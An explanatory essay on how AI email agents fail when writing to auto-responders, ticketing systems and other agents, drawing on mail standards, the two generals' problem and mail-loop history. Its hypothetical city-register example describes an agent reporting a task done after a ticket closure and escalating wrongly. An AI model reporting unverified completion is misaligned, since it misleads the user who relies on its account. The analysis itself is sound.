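# How AI agents fail when they write to auto-responders, ticketing systems and other agents

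## The agent, the automatic systems it writes to, and four ways the exchange fails

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model, the kind of text-generating system behind chatbots, to plan and take actions over many steps without a person approving each one. It can send emails to dispute a bill, ask for a document or request a correction to a public register. Many of the replies it gets are also automatic. A mail server returns a message it could not deliver, a support bot writes an answer, and a ticketing system sends a receipt. A ticketing system is software that turns each incoming message into a numbered case, sends notices about it and tracks its status. Sometimes the reply comes from another agent.

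These exchanges can fail through reply loops, misread acknowledgements, escalation errors and false completion. All four can arise from the normal operation of the agent and the systems that answer it, without an attacker or a malfunction on the office's side.

### The parts of the agent

Definitions of "agent" vary. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) use the word for a language-model-powered entity that can plan and act towards goals "over multiple iterations". Their two-week trial ran agents with their own email accounts on OpenClaw, an open-source framework that connects a model of the user's choice to messaging channels, tools, stored memory and a scheduler. OpenClaw is convenient to study because its documentation is public and most of an agent's configuration is in plain text files.

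The agent's model receives text and returns text, and each such round is a turn. For every turn, OpenClaw rebuilds the input from files in the agent's workspace (operating instructions, a persona, notes about the user and the tools), the recent conversation, and whatever has just happened, such as the arrival of a new email. The model returns either a reply or a request to use a tool, such as running a command, opening a file or sending a message. OpenClaw carries out the request, adds the result to the conversation and calls the model again. The agent therefore receives information about an office, or anything else outside, only as text from messages and tools.

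The model keeps nothing from one call to the next, so its memory has to be stored in files. OpenClaw has a curated file of long-term facts and decisions, and a dated log for each day. It loads the curated file only in private conversations. As far as Shapira and colleagues could establish, the model reads the daily logs because its instructions tell it to.

The conversation also grows, and every model can take in only so much text. Near that limit, according to OpenClaw's *Compaction*, the software replaces older turns with a summary and leaves recent messages intact. Before doing so, it can run a silent extra turn in which the model writes down anything worth keeping. The full history stays on disk, but on the next turn the model sees the summary instead of the older turns. By default the summary preserves identifiers, so a ticket number should survive, but no similar default protects the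 wording around it. A summary could shorten "we have received your request" to "the city is processing the request", and the model would then rely on the stronger claim in later turns.

Without timers, a program like this would do nothing until someone wrote to it. OpenClaw's earlier documentation describes a "heartbeat" that started a turn every 30 minutes by default, with a standing prompt to read a short checklist and follow it. A sample checklist begins with a quick scan of the inboxes for anything urgent. If nothing needed attention, the model replied with a fixed code word, which OpenClaw discarded without showing the owner anything. In newer versions, according to OpenClaw's *Heartbeat migration*, ordinary scheduled jobs replace the heartbeat. First-time setup creates one named "Proactive check", which also runs every 30 minutes unless the provider supplies a different interval. Owners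 can add jobs that run at fixed times, and OpenClaw's *Automations* also lists a Gmail trigger, which lets a new message start the agent. OpenClaw's scheduler documentation specifies that the scheduler runs in the gateway, the program that runs continuously in the background, and not inside the model.

An agent set to wake every half hour around the clock wakes 48 times a day. If an office aims to answer within five working days, or a week including the weekend, the agent can wake 336 times before the answer is late, and it could write again each time. The older standing prompt included an instruction against this: "Do not infer or repeat old tasks from prior chats." To save money, an owner could also run each heartbeat in a fresh session without the conversation history, which by OpenClaw's estimate cut the input from about 100,000 tokens (fragments of words) to between 2,000 and 5,000.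 The agent then starts without the earlier correspondence, unless a note or a tool supplies it.

### The path of a request

Take an invented example. A city's register of residents lists a woman at 12 Mill Lane. She lives at number 21, and she tells her agent to get the entry corrected. The agent writes to the city's records office. For the request to succeed, seven things have to happen:

1. The agent writes the message and hands it to an outgoing mail server.
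2. The city's mail server accepts it.
3. That server delivers it to the records office's mailbox.
4. The ticketing system opens a case and assigns a number.
5. A clerk reads the request.
6. The clerk acts on it.
7. The register shows 21 Mill Lane.

The register is the system of record, the database or account where the requested change would appear. The clerk's action is separate from the change in the register because a clerk can fill in the form and leave it waiting for a supervisor, or correct the wrong person's entry.

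Mail standards cover the early part of this path closely. *Simple Mail Transfer Protocol* (Klensin, 2025), the revised specification for how mail servers pass messages along, defines acceptance as a formal handover of responsibility. Once the receiving server answers "250 OK" to the message data, it must deliver the message, pass it on, or properly report the failure. The Internet Engineering Steering Group approved the revision as an Internet Standard in its *Protocol Action*. But the server that accepts a message may not belong to the recipient. Very commonly, the sender's software gives the message to an intermediate submission server, and the message then travels in hops. When an agent's email tool returns "sent", that may mean only that the first hop worked.

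Silence afterwards does not prove delivery either. If delivery fails after the server accepts a message, the server has to send a notice to the return address on the message's envelope, and an agent that never checks that mailbox will not see it. Sometimes the server sends no notice at all. Klensin concedes that dropping mail without telling the sender is "permitted in practice", but calls it "extremely dangerous" and reserves it for messages that are very probably fraudulent, risky or otherwise inappropriate. Spam filters judge this imperfectly and could plausibly misclassify unsolicited mail from an unfamiliar automated sender.

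### What writes back

The replies an agent may get from an institution differ mainly in what sets them off. Details vary between products and between offices, but the usual arrangement is this:

| Reply | What sets it off | What the sending program has to go on | Furthest point it can establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bounce | A mail server cannot deliver the message | The address and the error | The request stopped before delivery |
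| Receipt with a ticket number | The ticketing system opens a case | Sender, subject, time, case number | A case exists |
| Out-of-office note | Mail reaches the mailbox of someone who is away | Dates and text that the person typed in | Delivery to that mailbox |
| Status notice | A field in the case changes, say from "new" to "assigned" | The old and new values | Someone, or a rule, changed the case |
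| Automatic closure | A set number of days passes, or a clerk marks the case "solved" | The status and the clock | The case is closed |
| Support bot's answer | A message arrives at the bot's address or chat window | The message, help articles, sometimes the case file | A program processed the text |
| Another agent's answer | A message or a timer | Whatever its files and tools return | Anything from nothing to the system of record |

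Delivery notices have the most exact vocabulary. Moore and Vaudreuil (2003), in *Delivery Status Notifications*, allow five values. "Failed" is final. "Delayed" means that the server is still trying, so an agent that resends its request on seeing it may end up with two cases. "Relayed" means that the message has passed into a system that takes no responsibility for confirming delivery, and "expanded" means that the server has forwarded it to several other addresses. "Delivered" means that the message reached the address, which may be only the program that distributes a mailing list. Moore and Vaudreuil state that this value does not indicate that anyone has read the message. Hansen and Melnikov (2017), in *Message Disposition Notification*, define a separate format for read receipts, with which the recipient's mail program may report what happened to a message after delivery. A sender cannot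 simply trust a delivery notice, since anyone can forge one as easily as any other email.

The standards for the other automatic replies are looser. *Recommendations for Automatic Responses to Electronic Mail* (Moore, 2004), written largely to keep mail programs from answering one another, sorts responders by whom they act for. A service responder answers for an address where the sender presumably expects an automatic reply, such as a calendar that takes bookings by email. A personal responder acts for one recipient, and a group responder acts for many, as a virus filter does for a whole organisation. A ticketing receipt is closest to the service kind. The out-of-office note is the standard personal kind, and Moore says its purpose is to tell the sender that nobody is likely to read or act on the message for some time. Its useful content is a date and perhaps the name of a colleague.

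Moore also recommends that personal responders send only brief, plain-text replies written for a human reader. This is sensible for people, but it leaves an agent with a few lines of polite prose from which the model has to infer how far the request has got.

Ticketing systems add notices about the case, which is only the office's record of the request. Many offices automatically close a case when the sender has not replied for some days, even if nobody has dealt with the request. A support bot is harder to classify. If it can only generate text, it may write "I have forwarded this" without having done anything. If it has a tool that reassigns cases, the statement may be true, and the case has moved to another queue.

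An automatic message can be sent after the work is done. If the register itself sent a confirmation whenever an entry changed, that message would be very good evidence of the change, second only to looking up the entry. But the common notices come from mail servers, mailboxes and ticketing systems, which often have no connection to the database that holds the entry. These notices can show that a message arrived or that a case exists, but not whether the clerk has done the work or what the result was.

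### Where the four failures enter

Suppose in the invented example the agent writes on a Monday morning and copies a clerk whose address it found on the city's website. A receipt arrives within a minute: "We have received your request. Your ticket number is 48213. We aim to answer within five working days." The clerk's mailbox sends an out-of-office note with a return date a week away. On Tuesday the agent asks for an update, and the support bot replies, "Thank you. I have forwarded this to the right team." Two weeks later, a closure notice arrives: "We have closed ticket 48213. Reply to this message to reopen it." An automatic rule closed the ticket without any clerk having opened it, and the register still shows 12 Mill Lane.

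A reply loop is an exchange in which each automatic message triggers another and nothing in either system ends it. The receipt could start one if the agent replies with thanks under a new subject line, the ticketing system opens a second case and sends a second receipt, and the agent answers that one too. With the bot, a loop can start if both programs treat a courtesy as a message that needs an answer. The closure notice could start a slower loop, in which a note of thanks reopens the case, the rule closes it again some days later, and another notice goes out. Moore's recommendations address fast loops between ordinary mail programs, and Shapira and colleagues devote a case study to looping agents.

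A misread acknowledgement occurs when the agent takes a receipt, a refusal or a form reply as agreement, endorsement or progress. Strictly, an acknowledgement shows only that an earlier message arrived, not whether anyone acted on it. Almost every message in the example could be misread this way. In its notes, the agent can record the receipt's five-day target as a promise, and the bot's "forwarded" as "the city has agreed to make the change". The error is in how the agent read the message, so it is still an error even if a clerk happens to correct the entry the next morning. It also tends to persist, because once the agent has saved the wrong version in a memory file, it can take it as background in later turns.

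Escalation means taking a matter to someone with more authority, or from an automatic system to a person. An agent makes an escalation error when it raises the matter too early, too forcefully or with the wrong body, or fails to raise it when a person is needed. On the Tuesday, well inside the five working days, a complaint to the mayor's office would be too early, and one to a national regulator would probably go to the wrong body as well. Writing to a deputy named in the out-of-office note would be neither too early nor misdirected. Much depends on facts missing from the replies. If the city were about to post a court summons to the old address, a telephone call on Tuesday would be quite reasonable.

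The omission is harder to notice. The office may need a signed form or proof of residence that only the resident can supply, and the agent should then stop writing and tell her. Shapira and colleagues borrow a six-level scale of autonomy from Mirsky (2025), in which levels 2 and 3 differ on roughly this point. An agent at level 2 can carry out well-defined sub-tasks on its own. An agent at level 3 can also recognise when a situation exceeds its competence and hand control to a person before it gets stuck.

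False completion is treating or reporting a task as done when the system of record shows that it is not. In the example, the agent could easily read "closed" in the closure notice and tell the resident that the city has corrected her address. It could also make this mistake before the office has answered, by relying on the email tool's "sent" status. Whether the report is false depends on the register, so the same report would have been true if a clerk had made the change, even though the agent's evidence would have been no better. An agent with no access to the register can still report accurately that the city has closed the ticket and that the result is unknown, and suggest that the resident check.

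If instead it crosses the item off its checklist, the timer keeps firing every half hour, but the checklist has nothing outstanding. The model returns its code word, OpenClaw discards it, and the resident hears nothing, just as she would if the entry were correct.

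## 1975 to 2002: what an acknowledgement can prove

In 1975 the computer scientists E. A. Akkoyunlu, K. Ekanadham and R. V. Huber published a proof about two gangs of criminals who must act together but whose messages can go missing. Jim Gray, a database researcher, retold the story with generals in 1978, and it became a standard topic in networking courses as the two generals' problem.

Two armies camp on opposite sides of a valley that the enemy holds. If both attack at the same hour they win, and if one attacks alone it loses. The generals can communicate only by sending messengers through the valley, where the enemy may capture them. The first general sends word to attack at dawn. She cannot safely attack yet, because the messenger may not have got through. The second general receives the order and sends a confirmation. He cannot safely attack either, because she will not move without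 the confirmation and he does not know whether she has it. She can confirm that she received it, but then she does not know whether her message arrived, and so on.

A longer exchange does not help. Suppose some plan with a finite number of messages worked, meaning that both generals attack if every messenger gets through, and neither ever attacks alone, whatever the enemy captures. Consider the last message in the working plan with the fewest messages. Its sender hears nothing afterwards, so he attacks whether or not it arrives. The other general must then attack without it too, or the sender would be attacking alone. So the plan would work without the last message, which contradicts its having the fewest. A plan with no messages fails because the second general never learns the hour.

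Despite the proof, the first general can still be very confident that an order will arrive. If the enemy has a one-in-two chance of capturing each messenger, and the general sends ten with the same order, the chance that none arrives is 1 in 1,024.

An agent writing to an office usually has an easier problem than the generals, because the two sides do not have to act at the same moment. The sender needs only one trustworthy report that the work is done, even if the office never learns that the report arrived. The proof does apply to an agent that answers every receipt so that both sides can be sure they agree. Some message always goes unacknowledged, and the exchange ends only when one side accepts that. The proof also explains why silence is hard to interpret, because the sender cannot tell a lost request from a lost reply.

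### Why delivery is not enough

Messengers who always got through in time would solve the generals' problem, but an agent still wouldn't know whether an office had done what it asked. Saltzer, Reed and Clark explained why in *End-to-End Arguments in System Design* (1984), using the example of a program that copies a file from one computer to another. A perfect network would prevent dropped or altered packets, but the disk on the first computer could still return wrong data, the software could make a copying mistake, a processor or its memory could have a temporary fault, and either machine could crash halfway.

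Their remedy is a check at the end of the transfer. After the second computer has written the file, it reads the copy back from its disk, calculates a checksum (a short value that depends on the whole content) and sends it to the first computer, which compares it with the original's checksum. If the two differ, the transfer starts again. This check catches errors from any step, so the designer does not need to make each step perfect.

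"End-to-End Arguments in System Design" describes a case at MIT, where a network checked every packet on each hop between gateways, the machines that joined the local networks. Programmers assumed that this made the whole path reliable. But the check didn't cover data while a gateway copied it inside its own memory, and one faulty gateway swapped a pair of bytes there about once in every million bytes. Over time this corrupted source files of an operating system, and their owners had to compare the files with old listings by hand. Every check on the path could succeed while the file was wrong. Similarly, an email request can fail even though several mail servers have each properly accepted it.

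Saltzer and colleagues thought acknowledgements of delivery were perhaps the oldest and most widely known case of the end-to-end argument. The ARPANET, a forerunner of the internet, returned a small packet to the sender for every message it delivered. These packets helped the network control congestion, but they were never very helpful to application programs because they didn't show whether the receiving computer had acted on the message, and plenty could go wrong between delivery and action. Saltzer and colleagues concluded that the useful acknowledgement is "I did it" or "I didn't", and that only the target application can send it.

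In the city-office example, the records office is closer to that target than its mail server or ticketing system. But a clerk's "I did it" is weaker evidence than the check in the file transfer, where the second computer reads back what is on the disk. An agent can do the equivalent by looking up the entry in the system of record.

Saltzer and colleagues present the argument as a guideline for designers, and they allow exceptions. If the receiving machine accepts responsibility for making sure the application acts on each message, the sender might not need a second acknowledgement. But they add that the sender may still need one if the application can fail or refuse, and offices can refuse. Early acknowledgements also have some value on an unreliable system. An old MIT time-sharing computer printed "wait" after every command, which reassured users when crashes were frequent. A ticket number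 offers similar reassurance and gives the sender a reference to quote.

The reference helps the recipient recognise duplicates. A user who gets no response may log in again, and a program that mistakes a delayed acknowledgement for a crash may repeat its request. The network treats the repeat as a new message, so only the application can recognise it as a duplicate. Likewise, if an agent writes again without the ticket number, the office may have no easy way to tell that both emails are the same request.

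### Separate terms for separate stages

The standards of the following two decades gave separate names to the stages that "we got your message" combines. Moore and Vaudreuil published the first version of their format for email delivery notices in January 1996. Its 2003 revision has the five values already described: failed, delayed, delivered, relayed and expanded. The format reports the server's action separately from the error code, and a program has to read both. In one of their examples, a server cannot look up the recipient's domain. It sends a "delayed" notice after a few hours, then gives up and sends a "failed" notice after a few days. Both notices can carry the same code for a temporary error, so an agent that read only the code would keep waiting for delivery of a message that the server had abandoned. A "delayed" notice can also include the date on which the server expects to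 stop trying, which is especially useful to a waiting program.

"Delivered" and "failed" are final, but after an "expanded" notice, the sender may still get delay or failure notices for the additional addresses.

For read receipts, formally called disposition notices, Hansen and Melnikov define four main values in the 2017 text, which is the third version of the format:

- "Displayed" means that the mail program showed the message to someone reading the mailbox, with no guarantee that the person read or understood it.
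- "Dispatched" means that the message went somewhere else, for example to a printer or another address, and the user may never see it.
- "Processed" means that a rule or a server handled the message without displaying it. There may be no human user of the mailbox at all.
- "Deleted" means what it says, although the recipient may have read the message first, or may restore it and read it later.

None of the four indicates that anyone did what the message asked. The same field records whether the action was manual or automatic, so a program can at least distinguish a person opening a message from a filter moving it.

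The absence of a read receipt proves very little. The recipient's mail program may ignore the request for one, and Hansen and Melnikov recommend that programs not send receipts by default. A mail program must also send no more than one notice per recipient, whatever happens to the message later. If a filter handles a message on Monday and triggers a "processed" notice, the clerk's mail program must not send a second notice when the clerk opens the message on Wednesday. The sender has only Monday's notice, which doesn't show that the clerk has opened the message.

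Lawyers faced a similar problem with electronic trade. In 1996 the United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted a Model Law on Electronic Commerce as a template for national legislation. In its accompanying guide, UNCITRAL (1999) notes that people use "acknowledgement" for anything from a bare receipt to agreement with the content of a message. Article 14 of the Model Law deals only with receipt. If the sender has asked for an acknowledgement without agreeing on its form with the recipient, any reply counts, "automated or otherwise", as does conduct such as shipping the goods. Once the sender receives the acknowledgement, the message is presumed to have arrived unless evidence shows otherwise, but the text received is not presumed to match the text sent.

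In the guide's example, a business sends an offer and asks for an acknowledgement. The acknowledgement is evidence that the offer arrived. Contract law, not the Model Law, determines whether it also accepts the offer. A supplier who answers an order by shipping the goods has done more than receive the order, but Article 14 covers only the receipt.

If a requested acknowledgement does not arrive within the agreed time, or a reasonable time, the article lets the sender tell the other party so and set a reasonable deadline. Only if that deadline also passes can the sender give notice and treat the original message as never sent. A sender who made the message conditional on an acknowledgement from the start does not need these steps. Sending one reminder with a deadline would be sensible for an agent too. The article has legal force only for commercial messages in countries that have enacted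 it, and the parties can agree on something else. It probably would not cover a resident's request to a city register.

These rules may not last. In a May 2026 note on merging its electronic commerce texts, the secretariat of UNCITRAL (2026) suggests that they may be less necessary now, because business practice has changed, parties can make their own arrangements, and newer rules cover the time of sending and receipt. The secretariat would keep a 2024 rule on automated systems. Unless the parties to a contract have agreed otherwise, this rule attributes a system's action to whoever uses the system for that purpose, and an unexpected outcome is not by itself a reason to deny this. A company whose bot writes "we accept your order" could not disown the message merely because the company didn't expect it, though what the message commits the company to is a separate question.

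The sharpest distinction between a promise and a result comes from an earlier generation of software agents. The Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents, a body of companies and universities, published a standard set of message types, and the version by FIPA (2002) defines 22 of them in formal logic. When agent *i* sends "agree" in response to a request for some action, it informs the other agent of this:

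*I*ᵢ Done(⟨*i*, act⟩, φ)

Here *I*ᵢ stands for "agent *i* intends that", "Done" for the action having taken place, and φ for any condition that *i* attaches. A report of completion asserts "Done" without the *I*ᵢ in front. In the standard's example, one agent asks another to deliver a box, and the second agrees but gives the job low priority. That reply would still be true if the box went undelivered for a week.

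FIPA's *Request Interaction Protocol* (2002) uses separate messages for agreeing to a request and reporting its outcome. The agent that receives a request first sends either "refuse" or "agree". If it agrees, it later sends "failure", a message that the action is done, or a message with the result. Current agent protocols use task states for much the same purpose.

A message's type still does not guarantee that the message is true. In FIPA's logic, an agent that informs another of something must believe it, but the belief can be wrong. An agent with no access to a city register could send a correctly formed completion message because a ticket was closed.

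### How much a notice should change the estimate

Probability gives a way to compare these messages. Suppose that an office completes 60% of the requests it receives, and that its ticketing system sends a receipt for every one. Suppose also that it sends a "resolved" notice for 95% of completed requests and, by mistake or through automatic closure, for 10% of uncompleted ones. These figures are invented, like the others below. For 1,000 requests they give:

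| What the sender has received | Completed | Not completed | Chance of completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| A receipt, before any other notice is due | 600 | 400 | 60% |
| A "resolved" notice | 570 | 40 | 93% |
| A receipt, and no "resolved" notice by the time one is due | 30 | 360 | 8% |

The receipt changes nothing because everyone gets one. Bayes' theorem expresses the general rule, most simply in odds:

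odds after the notice = odds before × (chance of the notice if the work is done ÷ chance of the notice if it is not)

Before any notice arrives, the odds that the request is completed are 600 to 400, or 1.5. The office sends a receipt whether or not it completes the request, so the receipt's likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds stay at 1.5. A "resolved" notice has a probability of 0.95 if the request was completed and 0.10 if it wasn't. Its ratio is therefore 0.95 ÷ 0.10 = 9.5, which raises the odds to 14.25, a probability of about 93%. Friendlier or more confident wording in a receipt would change its ratio only if the office worded receipts differently for the requests it was going to complete.

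The 93% depends heavily on the assumption that only 10% of uncompleted cases get a "resolved" notice. If an automatic rule closes half of the uncompleted cases with that notice, the chance of completion falls to 74%. If the rule closes 95% of them, the notice adds no information beyond the receipt, and the chance is back at 60%. The chance also depends on how often the office completes requests. With the original error rates but an office that completes only 20% of them, the chance after a "resolved" notice is 70%. An agent that writes to an unfamiliar office knows none of these numbers, so it has good reason to check the result directly where it can.

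A receipt is slightly more informative if some requests get lost on the way. Suppose the office still completes 600 of 1,000 requests, but 100 of the other 400 never reach the ticketing system and get no receipt. Then 900 senders get a receipt and 600 of them get the work done, which is a 67% chance, compared with 60% for all senders. A receipt shows that the request arrived, and a missing one means it was lost. Saltzer and colleagues saw this reassurance in the old "wait" message, and it is a fair reason to look for a receipt and to investigate if none comes.

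Silence needs a different calculation, because its meaning depends on how long an answer normally takes. Suppose that half of all requests ever get an answer, and that the answers arrive evenly over five days. Of 100 requests, 10 get an answer on the first day. That leaves 90 senders in silence, of whom 40 will still hear something, so the chance of an answer has fallen only from 50% to 44%. After *t* silent days, for *t* up to five, it is:

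(5 − *t*) ÷ (10 − *t*)

This gives 37.5% after two days, 29% after three and 17% after four. If answers can arrive at any hour, the chance falls only from 50% to 49.9% after the first silent half hour, so an agent that wakes every half hour has no reason to write again at that point. The chance reaches zero at the end of the fifth day only because the example has no late answers. Real offices sometimes answer late, so the estimate would fall more gradually and never reach zero.

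These are the chances that an office answers, which can differ from the chances that it does the work. It may correct a record without saying so, or answer promptly and refuse.

### Replies that do not state their type

All of this assumes that the agent knows which kind of message it has received. Delivery and disposition notices carry their type in a fixed field, and a FIPA message begins with its type, but most replies from an office are ordinary prose. "Thank you for letting us know. We will make sure our records are correct" could be a clerk's agreement to make the change. It could also be a template sent to everyone who writes, which would be evidence only that the message arrived. To tell which, the agent would have to know how the office uses those words.

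FIPA required every compliant agent to implement only one message type, "not-understood", which an agent sends when it cannot understand a message. An email agent can do something similar by asking the office whether the record has changed, or by telling its user that the reply is ambiguous. But a language model can produce a plausible reading of almost any text, so the agent may never detect the ambiguity.

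Misreading does measurable harm even when it is rare. In the table above, 390 senders have a receipt and no "resolved" notice. Suppose their agents mistake one in ten of these receipts for a "resolved" notice. That adds 3 completed requests and 36 uncompleted ones to the group that appears resolved. The chance of completion in that group drops from 93% to 88%, and the number of requests that wrongly look finished rises from 40 to 76, even though the office works exactly as before. An agent that can look up the entry in the register does not have to interpret the reply, since the entry shows either the old address or the new one.

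## 1982 to 2004: how mail programs were stopped from answering each other

A program that answers a receipt can cause wider trouble than an agent that misreads one and misleads its own user, because another program may reply in turn. Mail engineers faced this problem decades before language models, and their defences still protect most email.

### How a loop starts

Suppose Ana emails Ben, turns on her vacation program (the software that sends out-of-office notes) and leaves for two weeks. Ben is already away with his own vacation program on, and neither program has safeguards.

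1. Ben's program receives Ana's message and sends his out-of-office note to her address.
2. Ana's program treats the note as a new message from Ben and sends him hers.
3. Ben's program treats that as a new message from Ana and sends his note again.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat.

Both programs are working as their owners set them up, and the owners, who would otherwise notice the problem, are on holiday. If a note goes out every two seconds, the exchange produces 1,800 messages an hour and 604,800 in two weeks, unless a mailbox fills up or an administrator steps in.

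Ticketing systems can loop in the same way. Suppose someone at a software supplier's support desk emails a customer's IT desk. The customer's system opens case 501 and sends a receipt with that number in the subject line. The supplier's system finds none of its own case numbers there, so it opens case 902 and sends its own receipt. The customer's system doesn't recognise 902, so it opens case 502, and the loop continues. At one message every two seconds, each side opens 900 false cases an hour, and the staff have to find the real requests among them.

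The number of notices doubles each round if each system sends two for every new case, such as a receipt and then "your case has been assigned", and the other system opens a case for each one. The original email causes 2 notices in round 1 and 1,048,576 in round 20. At two seconds a round, that would take 40 seconds, although real servers would fall behind long before then. Programmers call this "sorcerer's apprentice mode", which Moore defines as a bug in which one incoming message causes several outgoing ones, each of which triggers the same bug.

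### When a loop dies out

Let *m* be the average number of automatic messages that each automatic message causes. One message leads, on average, to *m* messages in the first round, *m*² in the second, and *m*ⁿ in the *n*th. If *m* is below 1, the loop dies out after an average total of 1 ÷ (1 − *m*) messages, including the first.

| Further messages caused by each message (*m*) | Average number in round 20 | Average total |
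|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | about 0.000001 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 0.12 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | no limit |
| 1.1 | 6.7 | no limit |
| 2 | 1,048,576 | no limit |

So a defence can work without catching every message. In the doubling example, a filter that stopped a random 60% of notices would reduce *m* from 2 to 0.8, and the average total would be 5. A filter that stopped only 40% would leave *m* at 1.2, and the notices would keep multiplying.

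Real filters rarely fail at random, though. A filter that misses one receipt from a ticketing system will probably miss the next one too, since the format is the same. An average over all of an office's mail can therefore mislead. A responder that ignores 99% of automatic messages can still loop indefinitely with a sender in the remaining 1%, because *m* is 1 for that pair.

### ARMM, 1993

One program can also loop by itself. In 1993 Richard Depew was experimenting on Usenet, a worldwide system of discussion groups. According to Templeton's *Origin of the term "spam" to mean net abuse*, Depew wanted moderators to be able to cancel posts after publication instead of screening them beforehand. This was controversial because cancelling other people's posts was normally a serious breach of etiquette.

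Depew's program, ARMM (Automated Retroactive Minimal Moderation), looked for posts from sites that allowed anonymous posting and issued control messages to cancel them. According to the *ARMM* entry in the Jargon File, a glossary of programmers' slang, the program's test for anonymous posts also matched those control messages. Each one therefore triggered another, and ARMM posted more than 200 messages to news.admin.policy, the group for discussing how to run Usenet. Each message added text to the previous one's identifier and subject line, until individual headers filled several screens.

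The flood of two hundred messages was small compared with the numbers calculated above, but it crashed at least one mail system and annoyed people who paid line charges to receive Usenet. The Jargon File dates it to the night of 30 March and Templeton to 31 March, which would both be right if it ran past midnight. Depew apologised. Templeton says Usenet administrators later brought newsgroup spam under control by applying ARMM's principles with better engineering.

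### The empty return address

Failure notices, or bounces, were an obvious source of loops. If a message cannot be delivered and its return address doesn't work either, the bounce will fail too. A server that reported that failure would send another bounce, which could also fail.

Jon Postel dealt with this in August 1982, in the mail standard that Klensin later revised. Postel wrote that servers should not send notices about problems with notices. Every email travels with an envelope, a set of addresses that the servers use and that can differ from the "From" and "To" lines the reader sees. Failure notices, called bounces, go to the return address on the envelope. To make bounces recognisable, Postel suggested leaving their own return address empty, which a server writes as `MAIL FROM:<>`. If a bounce then fails, the server has no address to send another one to.

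Postel offered the empty return address as "one way to prevent loops in error reporting". By 2008 Klensin had made it compulsory for bounces, and had also told the makers of automatic mail programs not to let them reply to any message with an empty return address. Moore permits automatic replies to use the empty address as well. If Ben's vacation program used it, Ana's would have no address to reply to, and the loop would end after one note.

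The protection fails if other software mishandles the empty address. Bernstein (1997) reported in *Tools in the war on mail loops* that some mail programs rewrote it as a non-empty one. In *Internet mail message header format*, Bernstein noted that others lost the return address and sent bounces to an invented one, typically taken from the "From" line.

Bernstein wrote qmail, a mail server program, and gave its automatic components a more general rule. Any message they send must rank lower than the one they received. Normal messages rank highest, followed by bounces and then "double bounces", which tell a local administrator that a bounce has failed. Within each group, a message that has passed through more servers ranks lower. There are no triple bounces, so every chain must end if there is also a limit on how many servers a message can pass through.

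So no component of qmail ever answers a normal message with a new normal message. People do this whenever they reply to an email, which is safe because they stop when they get bored or notice that something is wrong.

### Counting hops

Each server that handles a message adds a "Received" line to the top of its header. A server can count these lines and refuse a message that has too many. This helps stop messages that two machines keep forwarding to each other, according to O'Reilly's guide to the mail server sendmail.

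The limit must be fairly high, since some legitimate messages pass through 20 or more servers. According to Bernstein, administrators typically set sendmail to refuse messages with more than 25 "Received" lines, while qmail's limit was 100. In 2008, Klensin recommended a limit of at least 100.

Hop counting would not stop Ana's and Ben's out-of-office notes from answering each other. Each note is a new message with a new header, so its count starts from zero. If every note passes through four servers, no count goes above four.

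Even a forwarding loop can do enormous damage before it reaches the hop limit. Bernstein gives the example of a user with three accounts who wants all mail to reach all three, so sets each account to forward everything to the other two. The number of copies doubles at every hop. With a limit of 50 hops, the sender of a single message would get 2⁵⁰ bounces, or about 1.1 quadrillion.

Bernstein's remedy was a "Delivered-To" header line. Each account adds its own address before forwarding a message, and refuses any message that already carries that address. In the three-account example, the copies then run out after six bounces. The number stays small if only two of the three accounts use the line. If only one does, the other two can still loop with each other, and the total is a few hundred with typical hop limits. Bernstein wrote that "the war on mail loops can never be won", because other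 people's servers can defeat any method.

### Marking automatic mail

Moore's 2004 recommendations (RFC 3834) deal with loops of automatic replies. Their main tool is a header line called "Auto-Submitted". A program sets it to "auto-replied" when responding to a message, and to "auto-generated" when sending one on its own, for example on a timer. The value "no", or the absence of the line, means that a person wrote the message. Automatic responders should not answer a message marked with any other value.

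The mark works only if one program adds it and the other checks for it. Suppose Ana's vacation program does both and Ben's does neither. Ben's program doesn't check for the mark, so it answers Ana's marked note. Its answer has no mark, so Ana's program replies, and the two loop even though Ana's program follows the recommendation.

Several of Moore's other recommendations limit the damage in cases like this:

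- A response should go to only one address, which prevents doubling.
- A personal responder should answer the return address and ignore the "Reply-To" line. A person may have put a whole mailing list there, expecting only human replies.
- An out-of-office program should answer only if its owner's address appears among the recipients, so that it stays silent when mail comes through a list.
- A service responder's "From" line should lead to the person who maintains the service. If another program answers that line anyway, the answer reaches someone who can fix the problem.

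Nearly all of this is advice. In internet standards, "must" is a requirement and "should" allows exceptions for good reason. Moore uses "should" for the Auto-Submitted mark. One of the few absolute rules is that a responder must not blindly answer every message it receives.

### Remembering who has had a reply

A vacation program can also stop a loop on its own by keeping a record of whom it has answered. Moore recommends that it send the same notice to the same person no more than once in several days, with seven days as the default. Suppose Ana's program keeps this record and Ben's does not. Ben's sends a note, Ana's answers it, Ben's sends another, and Ana's sends nothing, so the loop ends after three automatic messages.

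*Sieve Email Filtering* (Showalter and Freed, 2008) specified this memory in detail for Sieve, a language for writing mail-sorting rules. The program must be able to keep a record of at least 1,000 responses, and if it has to discard some, it should discard the oldest first. Each record combines the sender's address with the response. In the paper's example, a script sends one notice to people who write about a software bug and another to everyone else. Someone who writes about the bug and then sends a dinner invitation gets both notices, since each contains different information.

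The program therefore needs a rule for when two responses count as the same. A notice might quote the incoming subject line, as in "Automatic response to: lunch?", so its text changes with each subject. Showalter and Freed require the program to compare the templates before filling in the subject. The owner can also give several notices the same name, and the program then treats them as one response whatever their wording.

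### Why ticketing systems are harder

A vacation program can stay silent with little harm, but a ticketing system is supposed to answer. Someone who sends it two different requests on a Monday needs two case numbers, and the weekly limit would withhold one. Moore therefore applies that limit only to personal and group responders, and a ticketing system is closer to a service responder. Moore also lets service responders reply to the address in the "From" line if the service's specification precisely defines this, so a receipt sent with an empty return address to prevent replies may still get one.

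Most receipts also invite the sender to reply, and the reply goes back into the ticketing system. Moore requires a responder to prevent loops if it directs replies to itself or another responder, but leaves the method to the designer.

The subject line changes with every new case number, so a filter that looks for repeated subjects treats each message as different. Moore recommends that responses carry another header line, "In-Reply-To", which identifies the message they answer. The supplier's system in the example above could have used it to match the receipt to the email its own staff had sent. If one system omits the line or the other ignores it, the subject may be the only way left to match messages.

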